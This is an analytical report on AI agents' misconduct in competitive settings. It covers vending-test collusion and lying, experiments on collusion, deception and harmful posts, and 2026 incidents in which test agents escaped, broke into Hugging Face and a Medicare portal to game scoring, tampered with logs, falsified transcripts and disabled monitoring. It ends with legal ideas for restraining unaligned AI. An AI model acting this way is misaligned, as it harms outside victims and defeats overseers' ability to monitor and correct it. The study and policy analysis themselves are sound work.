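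The balances come from TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs of the single-agent test, the highest score at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that figure as a result of competition, which makes collusion look more profitable than it was. TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and noted the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but colluded anyway. TechFeed reports that on 25 July Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

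### Whether bad conduct paid

Most of the failures that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8 have nothing to do with scruples, although its post is titled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", which suggests an alignment tax. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy notes about 100 times. It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, probably because long reasoning filled its memory and made it lose track of earlier events.

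Some of the gap could still be the cost of honesty. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If it did so partly by lying, as Fable 5 tried to, an honest agent would pay more for its stock. But Fable 5 lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it in the Arena. These models differ in too many ways for the results to show how much honesty costs.

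Price-fixing is also an unusual kind of misconduct, because a competitor that refuses to join can benefit. If two machines agree to charge $2.15, a third can charge $2.10 and take most of the customers. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and finished ahead of the model that proposed them all. By contrast, a company that refuses to pay a bribe may lose the contract to a rival that pays.

A cartel has the same problem as a group of ethical firms. Each member must give up sales to keep the agreement and can gain by breaking it. In Sol's case nobody enforced the agreement, and it failed at once. Opus 4.8 tried to enforce its cartels itself. It often threatened a price war against members who cut their prices, and warned one that it would run out of money first. These agents used private punishment to keep prices high, whereas the diamond dealers had used it to keep each other honest.

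### Training on what an audience likes

In the Arena, the agents were instructed to make money. Competition can also affect conduct during training, because developers adjust their models towards what customers respond to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, messages for election candidates and social media posts. Another language model, simulating an audience, chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the preferred messages and, in some versions, on the audience's reasons as well.

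The trained models won more approval, but they also deceived people more often. These are the results that El and Zou highlight:

| Setting | Gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

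The models behaved this way even though they had been instructed to be truthful. The audience rewarded whatever persuaded it and could not tell which persuasive claims were false. Shoppers have the same difficulty with the claims on a coffee packet, but a certifier can help them, and the simulated audience had none.

If deception produced the whole gain in sales, a seller with an honest model would sell about 6% less than one with a deceptive model. The true difference is probably smaller, since the training may also have taught the models to write better. Real customers also may not believe the same claims as a simulated audience, and they can remember that a product disappointed them.

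### A market with a written ban and a market with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether an enforcer changes what agents do. They used a Cournot market, a standard model named after the French economist who devised it in 1838, in which firms decide how much to produce and the total amount determines the price. Two firms each make two products, up to 100 units a round. If the firms together make Q units of a product, it sells for

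P = 100 − Q/2 dollars.

Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product for one firm is the more expensive one for the other. The firms cannot message each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits.

In the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800.

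A firm can earn still more by cheating on the division. If it also makes 20 units of its rival's product, it earns $2,000 that round, while its rival's profit falls to $1,200. The rival can retaliate in the next round, so two firms that expect to compete for many rounds may avoid making each other's product without agreeing to. Lin and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier experiment that language models often did this.

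Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured how unevenly each firm divided its production between the products, and how far one firm dominated each product (concentration). They compared both measures with their values at the Nash equilibrium. Any excess counts as mild collusion, or tier 1. Severe collusion, or tier 4, requires, for example, that a firm's production be more than 150% more uneven than at the equilibrium, or that concentration be more than 80% higher. A complete division of the market exceeds both thresholds.

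The market ran under three conditions. With no rules, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. With a written ban, they also read a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. With monitored rules, a program checked the published results each round and applied penalties from a fixed list. A firm first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35% of the round's profit to 75% and 100%, with a minimum of $200. A persistent offender could lose the right to produce for several rounds. After two rounds of good behaviour, a firm could start to work off its penalties.

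Becker's reasoning gives a rough idea of whether such fines are large enough. Dividing the market earns a firm about $356 more a round than competing. A fine of 35% of $1,800, or $630, removes that gain if the program catches at least 56% of offending rounds. At the highest rate, the fine is $1,800 and catching 20% is enough.

In the experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed in pairs against copies of themselves and each other, which made six pairings. Each set of rules had 90 runs.

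| | No rules | Written ban | Monitored rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The monitored rules reduced collusion in all six combinations, but the written ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the mean collusion tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Shleifer thought that moral persuasion has little effect on competitors without rents, and here the agents were also explicitly instructed to maximise profit.

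The penalties worked mainly by punishing firms, and few were deterred in advance. The program imposed sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction came in about the fifth round on average. Agents often changed course only after being penalized, and collusion was still strong or severe in nearly a quarter of the runs.

Part of the effect may come from the information the agents received. Each round, the monitored agents read a notice with their current status and an instruction to diversify their products, while the agents under the written ban read the same general text every time. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the clearer instructions.

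The tiers also measure how firms divide the market, not what customers pay. Lin's agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms do this with opposite products, 85 units of each reach the market and the price is $57.50, lower than under normal competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would grade this as severe collusion, although customers gain and each firm earns slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium. Some of the conduct the program punished may have been firms concentrating on what they make most cheaply.

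### Policing only the largest firms

A regulator may not need to police every competitor. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* found that language models colluded without any agreement and raised prices to as much as 200% above the Nash level. Requiring a few dominant firms to choose their most profitable response to their rivals' current output broke up the collusion and helped restore competitive prices.

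The two-firm market shows why this can work. If the rule binds only one firm, and its rival makes 60 units of one product and none of the other, the bound firm has to enter the rival's market with 20 units, because that is its best response. The rival then earns $1,200 a round by keeping to the division, less than the $1,444 it would earn by competing, so it has no reason to keep dividing the market even though the rule doesn't bind it.

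Binding some competitors had the opposite effect on bribery, because when companies from Convention countries stopped paying bribes, other companies' bribes became more likely to win contracts. A cartel needs its members to cooperate, so removing one can make it collapse, but a company can bribe or deceive without help from its competitors. Partial enforcement is therefore more promising against collusion between AI systems than against an AI that cheats on its own. It also requires the regulator to know the bound firm's costs and the demand for its products, since otherwise the regulator cannot tell what the best response is.

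### Agents that expect to be eliminated

Penalties did much less in a simulated market for internet memes. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents read about a real event, chose a meme about it and posted it to an online community. Popular posts earned "karma", the simulation's currency. Some memes were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mocked people for a disability or their religion, presented invented claims as fact or encouraged violence. The agents knew the site might remove such posts.

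Ten models each played under normal conditions and under pressure, where the agent had to reach a target or drop out of the simulation. Under pressure, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 39% to 61%. The agents chose harmful memes more often from the start and did not get worse as they fell behind.

Sakib and colleagues changed one element of the pressure at a time for three of the models to find out which mattered. A higher target, threatening language and an instruction to pursue karma aggressively each had no clear effect on its own. Adding the rule that an agent would drop out if it missed the target raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the language was calm. Similarly, Shleifer's shoemaker keeps her standard while she can afford it and gives it up when she would otherwise have to close.

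Unlike the shoemaker, who saves money by hiring children, the agents gained nothing by posting harmful memes. A typical harmful meme earned 5,244 karma if it stayed up, but the site removed harmful posts 30% of the time and deducted 3,496 karma for each removal. That made the average 2,622, compared with 4,428 for a typical harmless meme. So the less harmful agents did well in a tournament between all ten models. The top three chose harmful memes in 22–23% of rounds, and the bottom two in 88% and 92%.

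This is weak evidence that ethical competitors win in general, because the researchers set the penalty that made harm unprofitable. If the site never removed anything, the harmful meme would earn more than the harmless one, at least narrowly, in 59 of the 98 events. For the median event, the harmful meme becomes the better choice once the chance of removal falls below about 9%. The weakest performers were also small models that often misunderstood the events, so they might have finished last anyway.

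Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not deter the agents. After a removal, agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. But these figures pool all the agents, and the agents that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, so the gap could appear even if no agent reacted to removals. For example, if one agent chose harmful memes 90% of the time and another 20%, regardless of removals, and 30% of harmful memes were removed, the pooled figures would be 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise.

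In a separate test that gives better evidence, the researchers raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%. Harmful choices rose by 6 points without pressure and by 2 points with it, but both changes are small enough to be chance. When the researchers lowered the chance of removal to 20% in another test, agents under pressure chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often, while agents without pressure hardly changed. So the agents responded to the risk in one case, but not reliably.

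Agents that choose an option worth half as much as the alternative are misjudging the gain or the expected penalty, and doubling the penalty may not help if they misjudge the new one too. The Cournot program left less room for misjudgment because each firm learned what it had lost, what rate it would pay next and how to recover. The meme site removed posts at random and always charged in the same way.

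Pressure also made the agents' reasoning less useful to an inspector. Without pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43% of the time. When models were shown 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful, but agents under pressure in the market mentioned a concern about only 49 of the same memes. The measure counts words such as "risky" and "offensive", and its results agreed only moderately with the judgment of other AI models. It therefore gives only a rough picture of what agents wrote and cannot show what they recognised.

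The researchers also trained a small model, MemeAgent, to read each agent's reasoning and block harmful posts before publication. It made the right decision 97.5% of the time, while larger models without special training were right 63–74% of the time. But MemeAgent's input included a label marking each meme as harmful or not, so it could have taken the answer from there. On an outside collection of hateful memes, its accuracy was about 76–78%.

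### How far these markets resemble real ones

The vending agents' owner had told them to do whatever it takes, so some of their collusion may have been obedience. A company that gave its pricing agent the same instructions in a real market could end up in an illegal cartel even if the agent was aligned. The meme experiment complicates the obedience explanation, because an order to pursue karma aggressively did not by itself increase harmful choices.

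The agents also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were not real, and Andon Labs found that it used such arguments more than any earlier model. Such an agent might behave better with real customers. But awareness of the simulation can also discourage misconduct. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because collusion was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs reports that it considered what punishments the designers might have programmed. When it refused to misbehave, it seemed to do so more because of the possible consequences than because it objected to the act. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

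These two motives produce the same behaviour while the agent believes that somebody may punish it. They produce different behaviour if the agent concludes that nobody will, as it could have done in the Arena, where management ignored reports. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. The lab speculated that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the conduct. If so, the model was behaving like Becker's offender.

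The enforcer in the Cournot experiment had advantages that no real regulator has. It received every quantity and price immediately, whereas bribes and emissions cheating stayed hidden for years. It took fines directly out of profits, so no firm could be judgment-proof beyond the current round. The firms could not move money elsewhere, leave the market or return under another name. Nobody could bribe the program or pay it for a favourable result, as drivers effectively did with New York's garages.

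Even so, a firm could have found ways around the program, because its limits were fixed. One condition for clearing a firm's record was that market concentration fall to 0.65 or less, on a scale where 0.5 is an equal split between two firms and 1 is a monopoly. A firm can meet that condition while selling 77% of a product, compared with 64% at the Nash equilibrium. An agent that learned the limits could divide the market as far as they allowed, much as Volkswagen's software ran the exhaust controls only as often as the test required. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and want others to search for loopholes.

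None of these simulations included an agent that could attack the program itself. The agents could only trade, set quantities, post memes and send messages. They could not alter the records the enforcer relied on, stop it from collecting a fine or break into a computer outside the market.

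## AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into computers outside their tests. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal, and in July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. These cases offer some evidence of how enforcement works outside a simulation, although the circumstances favoured the enforcers because OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, have money and want to stay in business.

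### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do, and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. The company contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

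On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents' activity. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI thus learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the first break-in, and it told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a run of the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Monitoring did not help much when the people in charge let the work continue, as had happened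 at Peach Bottom, where government inspectors were on site while the plant ran badly.

OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

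The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions. On either account, the agents attacked a real company to score better on the test.

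The three investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong still objected to the terms OpenAI had set, and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary.

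### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The Australian case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

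OpenAI found the break-in during a later review of billions of training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and then at least 29 days to report it. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in the meantime, on 1 September, and the break-in did not come up. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

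On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Harmful software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

| Incident | First break-in | Developer's first reported disclosure | Delay |
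|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, to Services Australia | 83 days |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April or later | 30 July, to the public | Up to four months |

Hugging Face's case was the quickest, partly because Hugging Face was already investigating. Services Australia learned of its break-in from OpenAI, so without OpenAI's review the portal might have stayed open to other intruders.

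OpenAI has since become faster at detecting and reporting break-ins. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now monitored its tests in real time. It had told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which relays BBC reporting. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government sites and found none.

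California's attorney general alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported 27 incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, so the number of outside victims may be much smaller.

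Other companies have also been slow to disclose such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often did so weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped their test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how often agents do these things undetected.

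### Inquiries and lawsuits in the United States

By 4 August, fifteen US state attorneys general had written to Altman, directing OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing material and documents on security incidents and safeguards, and planned to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and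 Anthropic following safety failures*.

Hugging Face, which had the clearest claim, did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. A victim without the resources to sue may let a richer company avoid liability, and Hugging Face may also have wanted to keep good relations with a customer.

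Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that had not itself been attacked, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, which relays Politico, the non-profit argued that OpenAI had broken California's law against unauthorised access to computers. It asked for an order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

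On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks. He accused OpenAI of breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

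California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it held both named OpenAI entities liable for each violation, the total would be $400,000 for 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled customers.

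Having to give up profits might also cost OpenAI less than expected. It never meant to sell the research model behind most of the attack, so a court may find it hard to work out what OpenAI earned from testing the model carelessly. An order to change how the company tests models could matter more, because it would apply to future models and OpenAI could face further penalties for ignoring it.

California's claims were unproven in court when the state filed them. By the end of November, public reports showed no fine or criminal charge over the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins. The main effect on OpenAI so far has probably been that it paused training and delayed a model launch over safety concerns, neither of which a court had ordered.

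### Australia's search for an offence

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the same article, the agent broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Hacking laws generally depend on a person's intent, and OpenAI said the break-in was unintentional.

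On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. It plans to create a regulator that can test models independently and penalise companies that neglect security or fail to report incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, for companies whose models do something harmful that they had not taken reasonable steps to stop. British bribery law works in a similar way, and prosecutors do not have to show that senior managers wanted the offence to happen.

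Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". The legislation is due in 2027.

Until then, AI companies can largely decide whether to tell a victim. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. If the duty applied to every company, it would also mean that the more open ones were not the only ones to get bad publicity.

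The penalties need careful design, because a company that reports a break-in gives the enforcer evidence against itself. Suppose exposure would cost a company $50 million, and somebody else has a 20% chance of discovering the break-in. Keeping quiet costs $10 million on average, while reporting costs $50 million. If the law cuts the cost to $5 million for companies that report promptly, reporting becomes cheaper. The Australian review proposes some protection of this kind, although the government has not yet decided how long companies will have to report.

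### The company, its staff and the agent

OpenAI is a legal person with money and property, so a court can order it to pay. It could also lose customers and investors, which gave it reasons to cooperate before any court became involved. Its size makes it a better target than the shoemaker who can close and reopen under another name.

OpenAI's staff are harder to punish. In the Volkswagen case, people had designed the software to cheat, and American courts sent two of them to prison. Nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that particular employees were reckless, for example when the staff on call let the June test continue. That would be hard to prove against people who may not have understood what they were seeing. California has named two OpenAI entities as defendants and left room to add up to 100 others, but public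 reports name no employee.

The agents cannot pay a fine because they own nothing, but their developer can stop them. OpenAI ended the hacking tests on 20 July and by 23 July had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. It locked away the models' parameters, and on 25 July it stopped training the main model and others derived from it. It did all this within two weeks of the break-in, long before any government had finished an inquiry.

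Shutting down the agents resembles a quarantine more than a punishment. It can deter an agent only if the agent expects it and wants to avoid it, and there is little sign that the prospect of shutdown restrained most of those involved. But the LessWrong commenter quoted the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. An agent that refuses for this reason doesn't need the threat of punishment, just as some companies would not pay bribes even if they were sure of getting away with it.

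A developer can retrain a model until it behaves differently, whereas a court can make bribery expensive for a company but cannot change what its owner cares about. OpenAI has announced changes at several stages of training and more checks of how its models behave.

Retraining can also go wrong, and a model's good behaviour in tests does not prove that it worked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained while earlier agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages, and may have picked up the habit then. Stopping a model also does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

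### Why the attacks could be traced

Hugging Face had records of the attack, including the name of an OpenAI server, and might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. OpenAI had the agents' files and records of what they had done, and its staff could match the two companies' records within a day. OpenAI's records were decisive for the Medicare break-in because the agency had not noticed it.

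An AI without an owner would remove several of these advantages. If it ran on stolen or secretly rented computers, nobody would be obliged to keep a record of its reasoning or search through billions of past runs. An investigator might trace an attack to a machine and persuade its operator to switch it off, but the operator might know nothing about the AI. There would be no company to subpoena, and if the AI had no customers, a regulator couldn't threaten it with losing them. A court might be unable to reach any money it held.

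Even a company's records of its own agents are not completely reliable. Greenblatt (2026) reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, the investigators also found that agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts examined. According to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that could reliably do these things might leave its owner with no more evidence than an outsider has.

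OpenAI also knew where its models were stored. Yet on 29 July, six days after it reported shutting down the whole family, it found and stopped another version that was still running. If a model had copied itself to computers outside the company, OpenAI could not have relied on its own inventory to find every copy.

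## Whether anyone could enforce rules on unaligned AI

An unaligned AI that controlled its own computers and had no company behind it to sue might acquire resources faster than the people trying to police it. Some writers think law could still restrain it because it would need law itself. Others propose building obedience into AI systems before release, or relying on the majority to suppress any system that breaks the rules.

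### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), argued that people should worry less about what AI systems want and more about whether they obey the law. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they like cheaply and not fear theft or violence, rather than compare surveys of national values. Likewise, if an AI gets what it wants mainly by trading, its trading partners need not care much about what it wants.

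Hanson thought that while AI systems are not vastly more capable than people, both sides gain by working together, and the law settles their disputes. Once AI systems are far more capable, he compared people to retirees in a foreign country, who have little to sell and live on what they own, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. He thought people could prosper for a long time in such a world if AI systems kept the peace with them under the same law the systems used among themselves.

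AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South similarly enforced contracts between slave owners while treating the people they enslaved as property. Hanson said that people don't really like wild animals, because animals don't obey laws and are hard to form productive relationships with. A much more capable AI might see people the same way and so exclude them.

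AI systems might still hesitate to rob people because other AI systems could then rob them. Suppose 100 AI systems own 99% of the world's property in equal shares and humans own the remaining 1%. If the AI systems seize the humans' property and divide it equally, each one's share rises from 0.99% to 1%. An AI loses on average if the seizure adds more than one percentage point to the chance that the others will later take everything it owns. If humans owned 10%, the threshold would be ten points. People who own little may therefore be safer, since AI systems would gain less by robbing them.

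This protection depends on whom the AI systems' rule covers. A rule that protects every AI and no human is easy to state, and betraying humans under it would not make any AI feel less secure. If the rule protects only the most capable systems, an older AI has reason to object, because newer models may soon surpass it.

One reader of Hanson's post replied that a shared law would need effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power. The reader argued that markets became fair only when people stopped the most powerful from cheating, and that AI systems might stay honest if many of them competed. A single dominant AI would have no equals to fear, so under Hanson's argument it would have no reason to obey the law. Another reader asked why people who could build AI systems that value obeying the law would not also give them other good values.

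### Giving AI systems something to lose

A company obeys many laws because a court can take its money. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes a proposal to let AI systems own assets so that courts could fine them as they fine corporations.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a broader case for AI property in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law, people and powerful AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though a conflict would do both great harm.

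In a hypothetical example, each side receives 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent receives 8, and its victim receives 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 8 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0.

If peace also brings each side 5 from trade, keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent is worth 10, more than the 8 from attacking. Attacking is still the better response to an attacker, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these figures, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade were worth 11, a chance above one in five would be enough.

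Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. In an earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they wrote that a right not to be needlessly harmed, such as some animals have, would have little effect on its own. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, they emphasise contracts and point out that corporations and countries already have these rights. With enforceable contracts, the two sides can make many small exchanges over a long period, and an attack would end them all. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument on the EA Forum, a peace that rests on promises alone is fragile because a slight shift in the balance of power could return the sides to conflict.

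The weak point is whether people would have anything to sell. Carlsmith expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive for almost all work once technology is advanced enough. Trade can survive a large gap in ability, because an AI that is better at everything may still leave some tasks to people if its time is scarce. But people also use land and energy. If an AI could use these to run more copies of itself that did the work better, trade with people might be worth less than taking what they have. In the example, peace breaks down when trade is worth less than 3 to either side.

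Fines also work only if a court can still identify the AI and reach its property. An AI that can copy itself might have one copy that signs contracts and pays taxes while another breaks into computers. A court would have to establish that the two were connected, as it would with a shoe brand and its subcontractor.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AI systems ownership of their own parameters and the computers they need to run on, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A violent takeover would then be a wasteful way to get security they already had. They would also keep supporting the arrangement because it protected them from each other as well as from humans. This argument is close to Hanson's and has the same gap, since AI systems could protect one another without protecting people.

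*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that an AI might comply more readily with a recall, like those for faulty cars, if it were confident that the process would respect its fundamental rights. Its developer could pause it without violating a right to continued existence. That would reassure an AI that mainly wanted to survive, but an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would gain nothing from existing on a switched-off computer. Courts would also have to weigh the AI's rights against public safety before ordering a recall, which could delay an urgent one.

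### Building obedience into the agent

Developers could also design AI agents to obey the law even when nobody would catch them breaking it, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), by the legal scholar Boeglin, includes a short procedure that O'Keefe outlined in 2022. An agent following it refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information without bias, then weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to the person it serves.

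Such an agent would refuse some requests that an aligned AI might carry out, such as a swindler's request for help.

Boeglin argues that training AI systems on the law would have a lower alignment tax than other approaches, because developers have to avoid legal liability anyway. Statutes and court decisions also provide a huge number of examples. He thinks lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people agree about what is ethical, and points out that American appeal courts uphold over 90% of lower courts' decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions.

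No person can comply with all of the hundreds of thousands of American laws and regulations, and Boeglin does not think an AI should have to. He suggests that it could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce. This would make the approach practical, but it would also make obedience depend on enforcement again. An agent that had learned to respect only enforced laws would reason like Becker's offender and could ignore a law once it was confident that nobody was watching.

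Boeglin also assumes that, for the foreseeable future, most AI systems will act for a person or company. He acknowledges that if AI systems regularly acted independently, people might rightly be deeply concerned about what ethical considerations beyond the law those systems followed. His proposal is mainly about how to build AI that serves somebody, and it gives little guidance on dealing with AI that doesn't.

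Law-following agents could also cause leakage, as the bribery ban did. If nine out of ten agents refuse to forge invoices, the developer of the tenth can charge fraudsters more. A government could prevent this by requiring every developer to build law-following agents and punishing those that don't. It would then police companies and could rely mostly on training to control the agents' conduct. The requirement would not prevent lawbreaking by stolen models, models from countries without the rule, or models whose training failed.

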